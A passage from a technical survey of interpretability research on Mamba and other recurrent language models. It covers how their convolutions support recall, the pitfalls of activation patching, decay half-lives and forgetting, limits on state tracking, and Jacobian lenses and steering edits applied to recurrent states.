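Small models trained only on recall show more precisely what the convolution contributes. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* trained two-layer models on key-value lists such as "K 4 M 7 P 2 M", where the next token should be 7. It then corrupted the relevant key and restored the original internal activations one place at a time.

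In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the *next* key brought back the answer. In the example, information about M enters the state at P, two positions late. Mamba models whose convolution covered only one position failed to learn the task.

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) simplified a one-layer Mamba in stages, using a task with 16 key–value pairs and several queries. They set the transition factors to 1, then removed the gate and the activation function, and finally shortened the convolution to two positions. They retrained the model after each change, and accuracy stayed at 1.00. With a convolution of one position, which can't mix tokens, accuracy fell to 0.06. Guessing among the 16 values would give the same accuracy, so the model still had the values but could no longer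 match them to their keys.

The stripped-down model works like a hash table, a data structure that turns each key into a short code and stores the value under it. If e(s) is the code the model uses for token s as a value and k(s) its code as a key, the state is

h_t = e(1) k(0)ᵀ + e(2) k(1)ᵀ + ... + e(t) k(t−1)ᵀ

The convolution supplies the previous token, which serves as the key. To answer a query, the model multiplies the state by the query's code, which gives most weight to the pair whose key matches. The codes have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the other pairs add some noise, and a state of a given size can reliably hold only a limited number of pairs. Here the model writes each pair at the value's own position, so the delay that Wang and colleagues found isn't a necessary part of the mechanism. Neither they nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why the larger models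 have this delay.

Other evidence suggests that the convolution isn't necessary. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, report that a one-layer Mamba scored 99% on a recall task with several queries and 98% without its convolution. They tuned the learning rate carefully, because Mamba learned the task only within a narrow range of rates. Adding a convolution to a one-layer attention model raised its score from 2% to 99%.

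A plausible explanation for the difference from Koren and colleagues is that Okpekpe and Orvieto kept the input-dependent transition factors, which make the state depend on token order. With all transition factors at 1 and no convolution, the state is a sum of terms that each depend on one token, so it is the same whatever order the tokens come in. The state then can't record which value followed which key, however well the model is trained.

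This doesn't explain the failures in *Mechanistic evaluation*, where Mamba also kept its transition factors. The paper tried a range of learning rates, but they may have been spaced too widely. It also found that Mamba could solve another task, in which the key and value could be any distance apart, without the convolution. The first layer then carried the key to the value's position and the second retrieved the pair, much as in a transformer. So the convolution is probably not the only way to join neighbouring tokens, though it looks like the easiest.

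### Credit at the wrong position

The delay differs from model to model.

| Task | Model | Where the content enters the state |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Mamba, 370 million parameters | Name: one position late |
| Induction | Mamba, 130 million parameters | A: two positions late; B: one position late |
| Recall | Two-layer Mamba | Key: two positions late in nine of ten models |
| Recall | One-layer simplified Mamba | Key: one position late; value: on time |

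Suppose an investigator unrolls layer 39 on the station example to find which position supplied "Ben". Hidden attention would point to "and", because the layer writes the name into its state at that position. In this model, high scores on commas and conjunctions may therefore mark names, even though they look like noise. For the same reason, knocking out the link to "Ben" in this layer would miss the name.

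LaTIM corrects for the convolution within a layer but not for information that lower layers have moved, so the offset in a deep model may be larger than one layer's filter allows. To check, an investigator can take two prompts that differ only in one word and patch the writes at that word's position and the next few, one at a time, to see which changes the answer.

### States the model never produces

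Researchers who patch a model assume that it still works normally after the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this assumption can fail when a researcher patches only one direction of an internal vector.

Suppose a vector has two entries. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. The vector is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes B's vector to (0, 1). The second entry is now active, so the answer changes. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information, but the patch changed the answer through an entry the model wasn't using on either prompt.

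Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a transformer performing the name task. The direction was in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to that task. They think directions in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly move a model's vectors away from their natural distribution. They measured three widely used kinds of intervention, including shifts along an average difference, and all three had this effect. For example, if a model's natural vectors fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, at distance 1.41r from its centre.

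This doesn't matter if later layers ignore the directions in which the vector has moved, because the computation after the patch is then the same. A patch is harmful when it activates an unused pathway and still produces the expected answer, because the result then seems to confirm the hypothesis. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A patch may be good evidence that a layer can influence the answer but poor evidence about how it normally does so.

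Among the Mamba experiments, this objection applies most strongly to the averaged names, because adding and subtracting averages can create inputs that no prompt produces. The 95% success rate therefore shows that the model responds to these directions, but not that it normally relies on them. The patches to the convolution's separate terms support the same account without averages, though they too combine parts of two runs.

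Replacing a whole state with one from a matched prompt is safer than replacing it with zeros or an average. All the new state's numbers come from a single real run, and the two prompts have the same length and differ in few words, so the new state fits the text that follows. For this reason, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso preferred corrupted prompts for most of their patches.

Matching doesn't remove the problem completely. After Wang and colleagues replace layer 17's state, the other 23 layers still hold states computed from the original B, a combination that no single prompt would produce. Path patching adds to the mismatch by freezing values that would otherwise have adjusted. Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction to patch. During learning, they add a penalty that keeps the patched vectors close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language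 model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The penalty doesn't apply to a plain swap, which involves no learning.

One could replace every layer's state at once, along with the last few inputs that each convolution holds. If the rest of the text is the same in both prompts, the patched run is then identical to the corrupted run from that point on, so nothing about it is unnatural. But patching everything together no longer shows which layer carried the information.

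## Forgetting: what the transition factors show

Patching can show that a stored name matters, but each test needs a matched prompt and another run. The transition factors take less work to study, because a single run yields all of them. In state-transition analysis, a researcher multiplies the factors between two positions to see how much of an earlier write can remain in a layer's state at a later token.

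### Half-lives

If a head multiplies its state by the same factor a at every token, a fraction a^n of a write remains after n tokens. The half-life, the number of tokens until half of the write remains, is ln 2 / (−ln a).

| Factor | Half-life in tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
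| 0.999 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Factors of 0.99 and 0.999 look the same on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, but after 1,000 tokens, a factor of 0.999 retains about 8,500 times as much of the initial state as a factor of 0.99.

In a trained model the factor changes from token to token, so its average can be misleading. One token with a factor of 0.01 removes the same share of the stored information as 458 tokens with a factor of 0.99. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) deal with this by measuring elapsed time as a sum of step sizes. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen's models, the decay at token t is exp(−λ δ_t), where λ is a rate that training fixes for each head and δ_t is a step size computed from the input. The share of an item that survives is exp(−λT), where T is the sum of the steps since the item was written. A head can therefore keep an item for a thousand tokens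 if their steps are tiny, or lose it within ten if they are large.

A write can also keep much of its strength and still be a tiny part of the state. With a constant factor of 0.999 and writes of equal size, a write from 1,000 tokens ago keeps 37% of its strength but makes up only 0.04% of the total weight, because so much has been written since. If little has been written since, even a write that has mostly decayed can dominate the head's readout, because Qwen3.5 rescales each head's readout to a standard size.

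### One number, a profile or a matrix

In Mamba-2 the product is a single number, so one curve describes each head's forgetting.

In Mamba-1, each number in a channel's state has its own decay rate, so multiplying the transition factors between two tokens gives a separate survival fraction for each number. If a channel's step sizes between the two tokens add up to 0.5, a number with A = −1 keeps 61% of the earlier write, and one with A = −10 keeps 0.7%. The 370-million-parameter model has 2,048 channels per layer with 16 numbers each, which gives 32,768 survival fractions per layer for every pair of positions. Their average is a poor measure of whether an item survives, since a few slowly decaying numbers may be enough to carry it.

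In Gated DeltaNet the product separates into two parts:

(α_t α_(t−1) ... α_(s+1)) · (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) ... (I − β_(s+1) k_(s+1) k_(s+1)ᵀ)

The first part is a number, as in Mamba-2. The second is a matrix that records what later tokens erased. Mia and Amini point out that in Qwen3.5, where keys have length one and β lies between 0 and 1, the matrix cannot enlarge a write. The number is therefore an upper bound on how much of the write survives, and the actual amount may be far lower. With α = 0.99, if every later token uses the same key as the original write and β = 0.5, less than half the write remains after one token. If every later key is at right angles to the original, later tokens erase nothing and the half-life is 69 tokens.

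Most cases fall in between. For example, if a head has stored "blue" under the key (1, 0) and "seven" under (0, 1), then, ignoring decay, a later token with key (1, 0) and β = 1 removes "blue" completely and leaves "seven" untouched. If the later token's key is (0.8, 0.6) instead, it alters both. A lookup at (1, 0) then returns 0.36 of "blue", −0.48 of "seven" and 0.8 of the new token's value. How much of "blue" survives now depends on the query used to look it up.

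An investigator can trace one source token without the whole matrix by multiplying its key by each later transition in turn, then taking the dot product of the result with the final query.

### Half-lives in trained models

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measures decay on held-out text and finds two groups of heads, a split that emerged in training and was not designed. A write takes one to three tokens to decay to 37% in the six fast heads, and five to 322 tokens in the nine slow ones. In the slowest head, half of a write is gone after about 223 tokens.

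Decay can be roughly estimated from a model's weights without running the model. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this to save memory when servers store recurrent states for reuse. It estimates the decay of each head or channel by putting a fixed typical value in place of the part that depends on the input. The median decay factor was 0.969 for the heads of Qwen3-Next (a half-life of about 22 tokens), 0.942 for the channels of Kimi K3 (about 12 tokens) and 0.471 for the channels of Kimi Linear (less than one token). On real text, the estimates ranked the heads or channels in much the same order as the measured decay, with median rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. The weights are therefore a decent guide to which heads or channels decay slowly, but not to exactly how long they retain information.

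Yu and colleagues then tested whether the slow units matter more than the fast ones. They saved a model's state partway through a task, set the fast units to zero and let the model continue. When they zeroed every unit that they estimated retains less than 0.1% of a write after 16 tokens, the scores of Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next changed by at most 1.3 percentage points on six benchmarks, even though this removed roughly 60% of Kimi Linear's stored state. On reasoning tasks, zeroing the same number of units at random gave Kimi Linear lower average scores than zeroing the fast ones in all 15 comparisons, but the results for Qwen3-Next were mixed, so decay is only a rough guide to a unit's importance.

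Decay at a constant rate would always favour recent items. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba also recalls the beginning of a list well, and recalls the middle worst. The paper attributes Mamba's good recall of early items to a small number of channels that forget slowly.

### Survival without use

A surviving write affects the output only if the layer reads it. Suppose a state holds (5, 2) and the readout coefficients are (0, 1). The output is 2, regardless of the first entry's value or how well the layer preserved it. The gate after the scan can also suppress what the layer reads, and later layers may not use what the gate lets through.

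Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear a text with one hidden item, then set all the saved recurrent states to zero before asking for the item. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Setting the KV cache to zero instead reduced accuracy to zero. The slow heads had presumably kept plenty of information about the text, but this task didn't need it. Performance on harder tasks did drop when they discarded too much of the state.

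Low survival also doesn't prove that information is gone. As with knockout, another layer may already have copied the item to a later token, so a survival value of 0.00004 rules out only the direct route through that layer.

Changing the decay rate affects the models' behaviour. Mia and Amini doubled the decay rate of every recurrent head in three Qwen3.5 hybrids, which squares each α and cuts a 69-token half-life to 34.5. The models' written reasoning on a set of mathematics problems became 12% to 23% shorter, with no detected loss of accuracy. Halving the rate made the reasoning longer. In a test with a limit of 81,920 tokens, the smallest model wrote 93% more and its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 30.0%, mostly because 66% of its answers ran into the limit. The largest model wrote 73% more but lost only one point of accuracy. The experiment changes every head at once and can't show which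 retained content kept the models reasoning.

### Which words Mamba loses

Some short inputs can erase much of a recurrent state, and *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) presents a detector for them. In ordinary text, forgetting is more gradual and affects some kinds of word more than others.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, studied forgetting by trying to reconstruct a text from the state it left in a model. A Mamba model with frozen weights read a passage. A second Mamba, the decoder, started from the first model's final recurrent state and the contents of its short convolutions, and had to reproduce the passage. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each passage length from four to 256 tokens, then compared how often each token occurred in the originals and in the reconstructions. If "42" appeared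 ten times in the originals and six times in the reconstructions, its omission rate was 40%.

With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 at four tokens to 66.6 at 256. The losses at 256 tokens were uneven:

| Material | 130 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in news text, omitted | 50.8% | 22.7% |
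| Names of organisations, omitted | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Mathematical text scored 41.6 for overlap in the smaller model, against 69.7 for general web text. Tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, against 65.3 for versions in Standard American English. When the input was one token repeated many times, the decoder usually got the token right, but not the number of repetitions when there were more than four.

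Hossain and colleagues connect the losses to training. In a sample of the training corpus, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times, and determiners had the lowest omission rate. This explanation is plausible, but part of the difference may lie in how predictable the words are, not in how well the state preserved them. The decoder is itself a language model, so it can often guess "the" from the surrounding words but can't guess a telephone number. The researchers also found more omissions in less predictable passages, which fits both explanations.

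Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also fail to extract information that is there. The most extreme result, an overlap of 0.5 for 256 random number tokens, needs particular care because the decoder was trained on normal text, which contains nothing like such a sequence. The results on position are unclear because errors are more common at the start of a passage according to the paper's text, but at the end according to the caption of the corresponding plot.

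Limited state size alone can't explain these losses. The recurrent states of the 130-million-parameter model contain almost 590,000 numbers, far more than 256 tokens would fill.

### Room in the state

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* measures how much a recurrent state can hold when training requires it. On synthetic lists of key–value pairs, plain linear attention, the simplest design tested, could retrieve about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in its state, depending on vocabulary size. A single DeltaNet layer, with a state the size of one layer's in a 340-million-parameter language model, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens.

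Language models with the same state size use far less of this capacity. In the web text the study sampled, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context, so ordinary training rarely rewards exact recall. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. Together, these changes closed the gap with an ordinarily trained attention model in predicting such pairs over long distances without enlarging the state, but they made general prediction slightly worse.

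*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) investigates where retrieval fails. Each prompt gave a person's name, then a phonebook, then a request for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model could ignore every other entry and store only ten digits. One of the two Mamba-2 models tested has 8 billion parameters and over a million numbers in each layer's state, but its accuracy still fell steadily as the phonebook grew.

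Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled this model's accuracy on long phonebooks. Yarden and colleagues used prompts with and without the word to find out why the model did worse without it.

They first asked whether the answer was in the state. In a variant of the task with professions instead of telephone numbers, they trained probes to identify the right profession from each layer's state. With the flag, the probes did better and succeeded in earlier layers. This suggests that the model without the flag stores the answer poorly rather than just failing to read it.

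Next, while the model read the unflagged prompt, they replaced the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number with those from the flagged prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the original step sizes at those ten tokens by a large enough constant made retrieval almost perfect, and shrinking them made it fail almost completely.

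A larger step both writes more and erases more, so with the patch, the nine later digits erase more of the number's first digit. Retrieval improved anyway, which suggests that weak writing is the main problem. The product of transition factors would not show this, because it measures the fraction of a write that survives, not the size of the write.

The steps were too small even when the prompt had already named the person, because the model identified the wanted entry too late for the layers that should store it. A layer computes its step size from the current token's vector, so that vector must first contain the information that this entry is wanted. Probes could find this information after one or two layers with the flag but only after nearly ten without it, and the step sizes took several more layers to reflect it. By then, some of the early and middle layers, where patching helped most,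 had already updated their states.

Capacity and decay still matter, since accuracy declined on longer phonebooks even with the flag. The scaling experiment explains the failure but doesn't offer a fix, because it relied on knowing in advance which ten tokens held the answer.

### A bottleneck at layer 20

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a single layer that limits what gets through. They split the weights of each layer in the 130-million-parameter Mamba into components, of which a given input uses only a few. They then calculated an entropy for each layer, which is low when a few components account for most of the layer's work and high when many share it. The entropy was 1.04 in layers 0 to 18, rose to 1.19 at layer 20 and fell to 0.70 in the last two layers. They traced much of the spike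 to the bias that sets the layer's default step size. In slides about the work, they place the bottleneck at 83% to 90% of the model's depth in five sizes of Mamba.

They then multiplied 590 of the 768 activation components at layer 20 by two or five. Retrieval of a hidden item rose from 84% to 92%, and question answering from 66.7% to 76.0%, while an aggregation task stayed at 67%. They call these long-context tests, but the texts were only 1,000 tokens long, and inputs for another benchmark were at most 256 tokens.

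The improvement is evidence that layer 20 affects these scores, but much weaker evidence about forgetting, because amplifying the activations does not change the step-size bias. The meaning of the spike is also doubtful, because the paper treats the high entropy as a sign of a bottleneck, whereas the slides define high entropy as diverse information flow and low entropy as a bottleneck. The paper reports a gain of 17.5% on an instruction-following test, but its comparison of layers gives 72.5% on that test both with and without the change at layer 20. A retrained model called Stable-Mamba also scored higher, but it combines seven modifications that the researchers did not test separately.

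### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

A model sometimes has to track a symbol exactly as it changes, such as the order of three cups that someone keeps swapping. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that affine recurrences, a large class of recurrent layers that includes Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, can't repair small errors in such a symbol. In an affine recurrence, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector, and the matrix and vector depend only on the input.

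The proof is short. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves every symbol where it was, such as a swap followed by the same swap. Over the whole sequence, the state changes from h to Ah + b. If vectors c₁ and c₂ represent two symbols exactly, the layer must return each to itself:

A c₁ + b = c₁

A c₂ + b = c₂

Subtracting gives A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂, so the matrix leaves any error along the difference between the symbols unchanged. If the state is a single number and the symbols are at 0 and 1, the only affine function that keeps both in place is the identity, so a state that has drifted to 0.1 stays there. A nonlinear function can keep 0 and 1 in place and still pull 0.1 back towards 0.

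Errors then add up. If each repetition pushes the state 0.01 in the same direction, the state is halfway to the wrong symbol after 50 repetitions. Decay doesn't help, because a factor below 1 shrinks the distance between the symbols along with the error. Chung and colleagues saw this when they added noise to trained models. In Mamba and Mamba-3 the noise faded through general decay, while networks with nonlinear updates removed it selectively.

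They trained models on sequences of up to 60 inputs and recorded the longest test sequence, up to 1,000 inputs, on which accuracy was at least 90%. The table gives the best result for one-layer models and for two-layer models.

| Model | Odd or even count | Count modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | failed / 60 | failed / 60 | failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
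| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | failed / 100 | failed / 200 |
| Affine network with input-dependent gates | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Nonlinear network with state-dependent gates | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Affine models can evidently track a symbol for a long time if their errors are small. On the three-object task, how long each model lasted correlated fairly well with the time at which the spread of states for one symbol reached half the distance to the next symbol (0.87 on logarithmic scales). The theorem covers exact trackers with an affine update, but a stack of two such layers is not affine as a whole, because the upper layer's coefficients depend on the lower layer's state. The experiments use small artificial tasks, which are very different from following a variable through a program.

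A transition factor near 1 therefore does not guarantee a readable memory, because it preserves accumulated errors as well as it preserves content. The nonlinear network in the last row of the table computes its gates partly from its previous state, as an LSTM does. Removing that feedback made the state easy to split by token but also removed the means of correcting errors in it.

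## Unspoken intermediate concepts: reading words out of the state

Transition factors show how long a write can last, but not what it means. A lens can roughly translate it into vocabulary words. This is most useful for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, since no token marks where the model might store them.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) give Mamba-2 an unfinished sentence about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. The model correctly answers "Canada". For most of the sentence, its recurrent state also holds something that a lens translates as "Seattle", a city the prompt never names.

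### Lenses for the residual stream

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for each word. The logit lens applies these two steps to the vector v from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U norm(v)

This works only if the earlier layer represents words with roughly the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens does not require this. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b so that W_U norm(Av + b) is as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

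*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied both lenses to Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses returned the word the model had just read, because Mamba uses the same table for its input embeddings and output scores.

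They also tested steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They built each vector from the average difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that show its opposite. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, this changed the probability of the behaviour by at most 0.15, against 0.2 in a comparable transformer. Steering the recurrent state in the same way also worked. Steering the activations and the state together had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already alters the states.

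Researchers normally steer a model by adding a vector at every token. Paulo and colleagues instead changed the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV once, just before the response, by adding half the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English". The model then told its story about dogs in French. This is a single example, but it shows that the recurrence can carry the effect of one edit through later tokens.

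### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is poorly suited to finding "Seattle" because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that when a prompt requires an unspoken step, the tuned lens tends to show the output instead of that step. Their Jacobian lens uses derivatives instead of a training target.

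A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it lists how much each entry of the final layer's vector z would change, at the current position t or a later one t′, if one entry of an earlier layer's vector v changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over positions and a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂z_t′ / ∂v_t, for t′ ≥ t

scores = W_U norm(Jv)

The lens averages a direction's effects across texts, so it can miss a concept that the model uses differently in each context, even if the concept matters every time. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "Seattle" by 2 in every text, but raises the score of "north" by 3 in half the texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "Seattle" alone. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaging favours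 directions whose effects are large, steady across token positions and similar across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the readable concepts affect the answer. When a Claude model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. They swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The basic lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, which excludes many names.

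### A lens for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid extended the Jacobian lens to the states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. A layer's state at token t can affect the output through what the layer reads from it at t, or through what remains of it at t+1. Let r_t be the derivative through the current readout alone, and g_t the derivative through both routes. Then

g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

where A is the transition factor. At the last token g equals r, and the calculation runs backwards from there. The readout-only lens averages r_t, while the full lens averages g_t and so includes the paths through future states.

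If the state is a single number and r = 1 at each of three tokens, a transition factor of 0.9 gives g = 1 at the last token, 1.9 at the one before and 2.71 at the first. A factor of 0.1 gives 1, 1.1 and 1.11. The full lens therefore gives more weight to the parts of the state that last longer. Treating A as fixed is exact here because a layer's coefficients do not depend on its state.

The researchers fitted both versions of the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. The lens therefore measures influence over roughly the next hundred tokens and could miss content that matters only a thousand tokens later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also traces the original lens's readouts to predictions over a short horizon.

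### How often the lens finds the missing step

The main test used six families of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as an intermediate result in a sum for the order-of-operations family. For each concept, Wang and Reid recorded its best rank across Mamba-2's first 63 layers. Their score is the share of concepts that ranked within the top k, averaged over k from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. A score of 1 means every concept ranked first in some layer, and 0 means none reached the top 100.

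| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens, residual stream | Jacobian lens, state | Residual stream and state combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation between languages | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
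| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typing errors | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens beats all three residual lenses on all six families. Its lead on order of operations, 0.795 against 0.460, narrows against the tuned lens, which gets 0.666 from the same residual stream. Its leads on association and typing errors are large against all three residual lenses.

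As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens. This reduced the order-of-operations score to 0.164 and the multi-step score to 0.021. On poetry, the shuffled state still scored 0.049, about half the unshuffled score, so there is little evidence that the lens finds planned rhymes.

The other models gave similar results. The better state lens for each family beat the residual Jacobian lens on five families in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in the other. Adding the state and residual readouts beat the residual lens alone on at least five families in every Mamba model, so the state and the residual stream seem to expose partly different content.

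These scores measure how well a lens finds a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A researcher who did not know to look for "Seattle" would have to read 63 lists of words at every token, with nothing to mark which entries matter.

### Seattle and May

In the Space Needle prompt, both lenses detect "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". In the state of block 28 (a block is one Mamba layer), "Seattle" ranks first from that point through the last token of the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 at every layer over the words "its northern border", then ranks first again at the last token, in a later block.

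This is expected from the architecture. The residual vector at "border" belongs to that token and doesn't have to hold the city, while any information used later must pass through some layer's state. The trace can't show whether block 28 kept a single write throughout or renewed it along the way. It also doesn't show that the model used the city, because the question depends on Washington State, which the model might infer from "Space Needle" without going through Seattle.

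In another prompt, about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appears in the residual stream near the end but never enters the top 100 in any layer's state. Mamba-2 still gives the correct month number, 5. Perhaps the state carries information about emeralds, and the model works out the month only at the end, when it no longer needs to carry the month forward.

A word can also be missing because of a fault in the lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied Ouro, a transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed "Italy" from the second pass on. The concept was present, but the averaged derivative did not carry it across the boundary between passes.

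### Eighty words in a list

To measure persistence without choosing a favourable example, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. As each list grew, they counted how many earlier words appeared among the state lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3.

The number of words found depends heavily on the method. Using only 23 of Mamba-2's layers gave a count of 3.1. Breaking the lens's output down into a combination of up to 25 word directions instead gave 18.6. Neither figure measures the state's capacity or how many words the model could repeat if asked.

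The saved results for the top-five count also don't record which words the lens found. They could mostly be the last few on the list, which would be weak evidence of long memory. For comparison, 2.1 words showed up in the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, but a transformer has less need to keep old words there because it has a KV cache.

### Naming a concept without using it

The next question is whether changing the readable concept changes the answer. Let a and b be the lens directions, each of length one, for the concept to remove and the concept to insert. Wang and Reid compared the exchange that Gurnee and colleagues used with a new edit, sign-guarded steering, which replaces the state h by

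h + |h · a| (b − a)

Suppose that a and b are at right angles and that the state has a component of 1 along "Canada" and 2 along "Brazil". Exchanging the components gives 2 and 1, which moves the state away from Brazil. The guarded edit gives 0 and 3. It moves the state towards the new concept whatever the starting values.

The first test used simple category questions. For example, when a model would have named Canada as a country, the edit pushed it towards Brazil. An edit counted as successful if the new word entered the top five predictions. With guarded edits to both the residual stream and the state, Mamba-2 succeeded in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 using exchange. Editing the state alone succeeded in 258 trials, compared with one using exchange. State edits of the same size in random directions never succeeded, so the direction matters. The intervention is still strong, because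 it applies at every token of the prompt across the middle half of the layers.

In the two-step test, the edit replaced the unspoken concept and succeeded only if the model gave the answer that follows from the new concept. The table gives the results of guarded edits to the state alone. Nemotron-3.5 is an Nvidia hybrid with Mamba-2 and attention layers.

| Model | Category question: new word in top five | Two-step question: correct new answer | Two-step question: named the new concept instead |
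|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 31 of 90 |

Without an edit, each of the three Mamba models gave the "new" answer once, so Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 show almost no effect. Editing the residual stream as well made the models name the concept itself more often. For a question about Einstein's first name, replacing Einstein with Newton should produce "Isaac", but all four models produced "Newton". On Mamba-3, the joint edit reduced the number of correct new answers from 16 to zero. In one of those trials, an elephant was replaced with a snake. The state edit alone produced the right answer, "tongue", while the joint edit produced "snake".

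A lens direction is constructed to make a word more likely, so a strong push along it can make the model output the word without reasoning from it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separate these two effects in transformers. They trained models to track a value through a series of moves, then altered the internal record of that value. In two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time. In two ordinary language tasks, however, effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural difference between activations, and edits of natural size had little effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit counts as changing the model's working state only if a later step computes with the new value, a criterion that most of the Mamba edits do not meet.

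This may be because small models are bad at two-step questions, rather than because of a weakness in recurrent states. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, gave only two correct new answers in 90 under guarded steering, and Mamba-2 answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly. The much higher success rates on Claude fit that explanation, but no one has repeated the test on a large, purely recurrent model.

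A removal experiment raises more doubt about whether Mamba-2 needs the readable content. At each position in all 33 middle layers, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the lens directions that best described the state. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have other copies of the information, as in the knockout experiments, or it may not use these directions for those answers.

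The state can still carry an inserted word to a later report. The researchers told the models that someone might insert a word into their activations, inserted one into the state during the question, and began the answer with a claim to have detected it. The inserted word was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials for Nemotron and 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, but only 4 of 99 for Mamba-2.

### Finding the token that wrote the concept

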